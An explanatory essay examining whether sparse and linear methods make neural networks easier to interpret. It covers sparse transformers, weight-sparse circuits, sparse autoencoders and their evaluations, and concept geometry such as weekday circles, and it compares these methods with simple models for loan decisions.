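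## Whether sparsity and linearity make large neural networks easier to follow

A bank may lose little accuracy by using a small decision tree for loan decisions, but no one has a small tree that can write text. Neural networks write text using millions or billions of weights. Since researchers can't replace these networks with simple models, some try to give them the properties that make simple models readable, namely few parts and effects that add up.

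### Weighted sums with a bend

Each unit in a neural network takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a nonlinear function to it, often one that turns negative totals into zero. Suppose a unit in a loan network computes the debt ratio in percent, minus five times the years in the job, minus 20. For an applicant with a debt ratio of 40% and two years in the job, it outputs 10. For one with 20% and four years, the total is −20, so it outputs 0, and a slightly higher debt ratio would not change that. The next layer takes weighted sums of many such outputs and applies the nonlinear function again. Without these functions, the whole network would be equivalent to a single linear model, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is also a weighted sum.

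A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each one. Every layer reads these numbers and adds to them, and "attention" steps copy information from one token to another. The last layer gives a probability for each possible next token.

Reading such a network unit by unit usually fails, because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has units by giving each concept a pattern across many units. Researchers also call these concepts features, though they aren't inputs. For example, two units can store three concepts as arrows on a sheet of paper, 120 degrees apart. The first unit then responds to all three. The network reads a concept by measuring how far its activity points along that concept's arrow. If only the first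 concept is present, the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the bend removes the negative ones. If two are present, their readings are only 0.5 each, so the scheme works best for concepts that rarely occur together. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that the number of concepts can grow exponentially with the number of units, even if the network reads each one with a simple weighted sum.

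In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) produced this mixing on purpose. They trained a small language model on children's stories and let only 8 of the 8,192 units in each layer be active at a time. Each unit they inspected responded to one recognisable thing, such as loud sounds or the moral at the end of a story. When they trained ordinary layers to imitate the sparse ones, each ordinary unit mixed about 150 of the sparse units.

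In another test, GPT-4o-mini described each unit from the texts that activated it most, then used the description to pick out which new excerpts would activate it. It was right 87% of the time for the sparse model and 61% for an ordinary model that predicted text equally well, compared with 50% for guessing. The sparse model needed eight times as many units to predict text that well.

### Setting most of the weights to zero

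Another way to make a network easier to follow is to remove connections. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Python code at OpenAI. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights and set the rest to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

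They then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, such as a single or double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they froze as many of the model's parts as they could at their average activity while keeping the error low. The unfrozen parts form the task's circuit, and its size is the number of nonzero weights that connect them. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well. Freezing only the circuit badly hurt performance, so the model did depend on it.

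The circuit for closing strings has nine connections. One unit detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the string, an attention step uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value. A person who knows this can predict which mark the model will choose.

Another circuit helped the researchers find the model's mistakes. The model determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by marking each opening bracket and averaging the marks over all the text so far. It treats a high average as a sign of a list inside a list. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 40 tokens give 0.05, which is lower than the 0.1 from one bracket in 10 tokens. The researchers therefore expected the model to fail on long nested lists, and it did. Putting stray opening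 brackets in a comment before an ordinary list also made it fail. Long lists caused errors in dense models of similar ability too. This is a convincing example of people noticing a fault by reading a network, much as doctors could with the pneumonia model's graphs.

Setting more weights to zero in a model of a given size shrinks its circuits but makes its predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and predicts better, but sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense ones of equal ability. Gao and colleagues also struggled to keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they doubt that sparse models will ever match the leading ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still describes scale and the amount of computing needed as obstacles.

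The evidence about people is also limited. The researchers chose three circuits that looked simple and worked them out by hand, which took about a day each. The six main channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, so someone who started from the weights, with no task in mind, would have trouble finding the circuit.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tried to explain individual weights without relying on a task. They set one weight at a time to zero, recorded where in a text the model's predictions changed, and asked a language model for a short rule describing those places. They then tested the rule on new text by restoring the weight only where the rule applied and, separately, only where it did not. The rule passed if the first recovered at least 75% of the weight's effect,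 the second recovered at most 25%, and the rule applied to no more than half of the text.

About 15% and 10% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models had a rule that reliably passed, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense ones. This is progress, but most nonzero weights still have no such rule. A passing rule also describes only when a weight matters, whereas a regulator can see from a weight in the bank's formula how much the score changes.

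To study an existing dense model, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside it, with linear maps to translate activity between the two. When they changed the sparse model's quotation-mark unit and translated that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other quotation mark. A similar attempt to make it produce a colon had a weaker effect.

### A few entries from a very large dictionary

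A sparse autoencoder leaves the network's weights alone and rewrites its activity instead. It is a small second network that learns a dictionary of directions and describes the activity at each token as a sum of a few of them:

minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ zⱼ, where x̂ = b + Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ

Here x is the network's activity at one token and x̂ is the reconstruction. Each dⱼ is the direction of one dictionary entry, zⱼ is how active that entry is (zero or more), and b is a constant. The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty from sparse linear models, applied to the entries' activity instead of to weights, and it has the same drawback of shrinking the values it keeps. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues avoid this shrinkage in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k most active entries. Afterwards, a person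 or a language model labels each entry based on the texts that activate it.

Allowing more active entries makes the reconstruction more faithful but gives people more to read. In the 2024 experiments, it also made the entries harder to describe with simple patterns of words. Enlarging the dictionary improves the reconstruction without adding active entries, but this is useful only up to a point. An autoencoder with unlimited entries would explain nothing if it gave every possible state its own entry, even though it could then reconstruct each state perfectly with one active entry.

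The largest autoencoder in that study had 16 million entries and described the activity of GPT-4. When the researchers replaced GPT-4's real activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% as much computing. The autoencoder therefore leaves out information that GPT-4 uses to predict text, and people can't see that information by reading the entries.

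A dictionary can also be very large even if few of its entries are active at once. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries of 73,728 entries for a small Google model, with 160 active per token in one typical setting. Those 160 are five times the limit of 32 concepts that Ramaswamy and colleagues recommended, and a paragraph has a hundred or more tokens. Reading the labels of all 16 million entries for GPT-4 would take 185 days nonstop at one per second. A person may be able to follow part of one case but not the whole model, as with a very deep decision tree. A regulator who wants to know whether a bank's language model ever uses an applicant's religion would have to search the whole dictionary, and might still miss the concept if the dictionary has no entry for it.

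### Testing the dictionary

Nobody knows the true concepts in a real language model, so *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested the method on artificial activity made from 3,200 known directions. In the more realistic version, some directions were common and others rare. All four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, mainly the most common ones. The best type, which keeps a fixed number of entries, recovered 43%.

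On real language models, the researchers compared normal autoencoders with versions in which they held some parts at or near randomly chosen values. On how well a language model could describe their entries, the random versions scored 0.87 and the normal ones 0.90. On making targeted changes to the network's output, the random versions scored 0.73 and the normal ones 0.72. A readable label is therefore weak evidence that the autoencoder has found something the network uses.

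The small model trained on children's stories is a fairer test because its true units are known and it works with real language. An autoencoder's directions had an average similarity of only 0.47 to those units, where 1 is a perfect match. A transcoder, which learns to imitate a layer's calculation instead of reconstructing its output, reached 0.71, probably because it has to learn what activates each unit as well as what the unit adds.

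People also use dictionary entries to change a model's output. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, describe an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which its model was asked how to get to a nearby shop. The model normally advised walking, but when an entry for "transit infrastructure" was raised to five times its maximum, it advised walking across a bridge. Ronge and colleagues reproduced the basic effect in Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, but found it fragile, because it depended on the layer, the strength of the change and the context. Entries on similar themes were also hard to tell apart. Only someone who runs the model can raise an entry, so a refused applicant would still have to change the input.

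To predict what the model will do, a person would have to combine the effects of many entries, which is easy only if the combined effect is the sum of the separate ones. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) tested whether it is, using three language models and six kinds of behaviour, such as making verbs agree with their subjects. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active entries, removed different combinations and measured the effect on the output. They then fitted a formula with one number per entry to 256 combinations and tested it on 128 others.

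The simple sums worked well. For verb agreement in one model, they left about 2% of the variation unexplained, compared with 12% when the researchers replaced the entries with rotated mixtures of them. The predicted order of the combinations had an average correlation of 0.978 with the true order. Adding a term for each of the 120 pairs raised the correlation in all 18 settings, to an average of 0.996. But when the researchers used combinations of entries to influence the model while it answered exam questions, the correlation was only 0.59 without the pair terms and 0.78 with them.

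A linear formula can therefore describe small subtractions from the model's activity better than deliberate pushes. The 16 entries are also only part of that activity. The researchers held the rest fixed, and each new prompt needs a new formula. None of this shows that a person could predict the next word by looking at the active entries.

### Concepts as straight directions

Sparse autoencoders are based on the linear representation hypothesis, which is that each concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activity. Under this hypothesis, a weighted sum of unit activities measures how strongly a concept is present, and adding the concept's direction to the activity strengthens it. If the hypothesis holds, a person can describe a concept's effect much as they would describe a weight. A plausible reason for networks to represent concepts this way is that every layer starts with weighted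 sums, so it can measure a concept in one step.

In a famous example from older language models, which assigned each word a list of numbers, taking "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a result close to "queen". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that one set of word representations solved 75% of such puzzles in one test but under 30% in a larger one. The choice of concept also matters. In a network trained on records of the board game Othello, researchers first tried to tell black pieces from white ones, and a weighted sum could do this only 62% to 75% of the time. The network did represent the board in a simple form, because a weighted sum could tell the current player's pieces from the opponent's 99% of the time.

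Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that all concepts are straight directions, from a weak one, that some are. A few counterexamples can refute the strong version, but the weak one is almost impossible to refute. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong version almost certainly false for language models, but says straight directions can approximate some concepts, often over a useful range.

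### Weekdays in a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) give the best-known counterexample in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They grouped similar entries in sparse autoencoders and found that language models represent the days of the week as points on one circle and the months as points on another. Day number d lies near the point (cos(2πd/7), sin(2πd/7)). A single line would put Monday and Sunday at opposite ends, although they are neighbours.

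The circle lies in a flat plane, so two straight directions can describe it, but neither means much alone. Engels and colleagues count a concept as truly two-dimensional if no rotation of the axes splits it into two independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. By this test, latitude and longitude are two separate concepts if they vary independently. The two coordinates of a point on a circle are not independent, because knowing one leaves at most two possible values for the other. The researchers found few other interpretable shapes of this kind, so circles may be exceptions.

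To test whether models use the circle, researchers asked two small open models questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" They moved a layer's activity on the circle to another day's point and replaced the rest of that layer's activity with its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer nearly as much as replacing all of the layer's activity did.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers questions about months by adding numbers, rather than by moving round the circle. Asked for the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It uses the same 28 units for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. When the researchers copied the internal result from a month question into an addition question, the model usually answered with the expected sum, such as 14, or with that number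 plus 100. The two studies are compatible if the circle only identifies the month in the question and the adding happens elsewhere.

Knowing the real method helps people predict mistakes. If the model moved around a circle, going from December to February would be no harder than going from March to May. With ordinary addition, the model adds 12 and 2 to get 14, then has to convert 14 back into a month. Most of its mistakes were on questions that pass the end of the year. On some longer questions that it got wrong, such as twenty months after October, it had often computed the correct sum of 30 and then failed to convert it.

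The gaps between the days on the circle can also mislead people. Engels and colleagues saw that "very early on Monday" moved Monday's point towards Sunday, and suggested that the circle represents time continuously. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) found that these shifts were at most 6.3 degrees in Llama-3.1-8B, where neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and that phrases like "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving a day's point halfway to the next day changed the model's prediction of an hour by less than 0.02 hours, but an equally large push in another direction changed it by one to two hours. The model seems to represent the days as seven separate states that happen to form a circle.

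An autoencoder can hide a concept's shape altogether. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) show in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that an autoencoder may cover a curved concept with many entries, each for a small stretch of it. Someone reading the list of active entries would see "Monday" but not that Sunday is next to it.

### Sparse autoencoders for tables

Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *XNNTAB*, apply the method to tabular data, the kind a bank has. They train a small neural network on a table, fit a sparse autoencoder to its last hidden layer, and retrain the output layer on the reconstruction. Because the remaining steps are linear, the researchers can merge them, which makes the final score a weighted sum of the dictionary entries' activations. A separate program then looks for a short rule describing the cases that strongly activate each entry.

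The table shows four of the seven datasets. Each score is F1 averaged over the classes. F1 balances false alarms against missed cases, and a perfect score is 1.

| Dataset | Logistic regression | Decision tree | XNNTAB | XGBoost | Active entries per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.700 | 0.716 | 19 |
| Spam emails | 0.921 | 0.915 | 0.948 | 0.957 | 3.3 |
| Hand gestures | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.634 | 0.638 | 32 |
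| Forest cover | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.878 | 0.942 | 115 |

XNNTAB is clearly better than the two simple models on the gesture data, but only ties with logistic regression on the credit data. Its rules for credit have 2.9 conditions on average, so explaining one decision with 19 active entries would take about 55 conditions. Elhadri and colleagues accept that so many entries limit interpretability. They didn't compare XNNTAB with additive models such as explainable boosting machines, which might have achieved some of its improvement over the simple models with fewer parts.

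The rules are also incomplete. One spam rule applies to emails in which the word "edu" is rare, exclamation marks are fairly common and the longest run of capitals has at least ten letters. It covers only 42% of the training emails that strongly activate its entry, so a person can't tell whether the entry is active when an email doesn't fit the rule. Even when the rule applies, it doesn't show how active the entry is, which a person would have to know to calculate the weighted sum. The program found no rule for some entries.

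The weights show which way each entry pushes the prediction, but a loan officer couldn't calculate a decision from the rules, and a refused applicant couldn't reliably use them to find a change that would reverse the decision. Elhadri and colleagues didn't test the rules on people. On the credit data, a bank could instead use logistic regression, which had the same score and gives a weight for every input.
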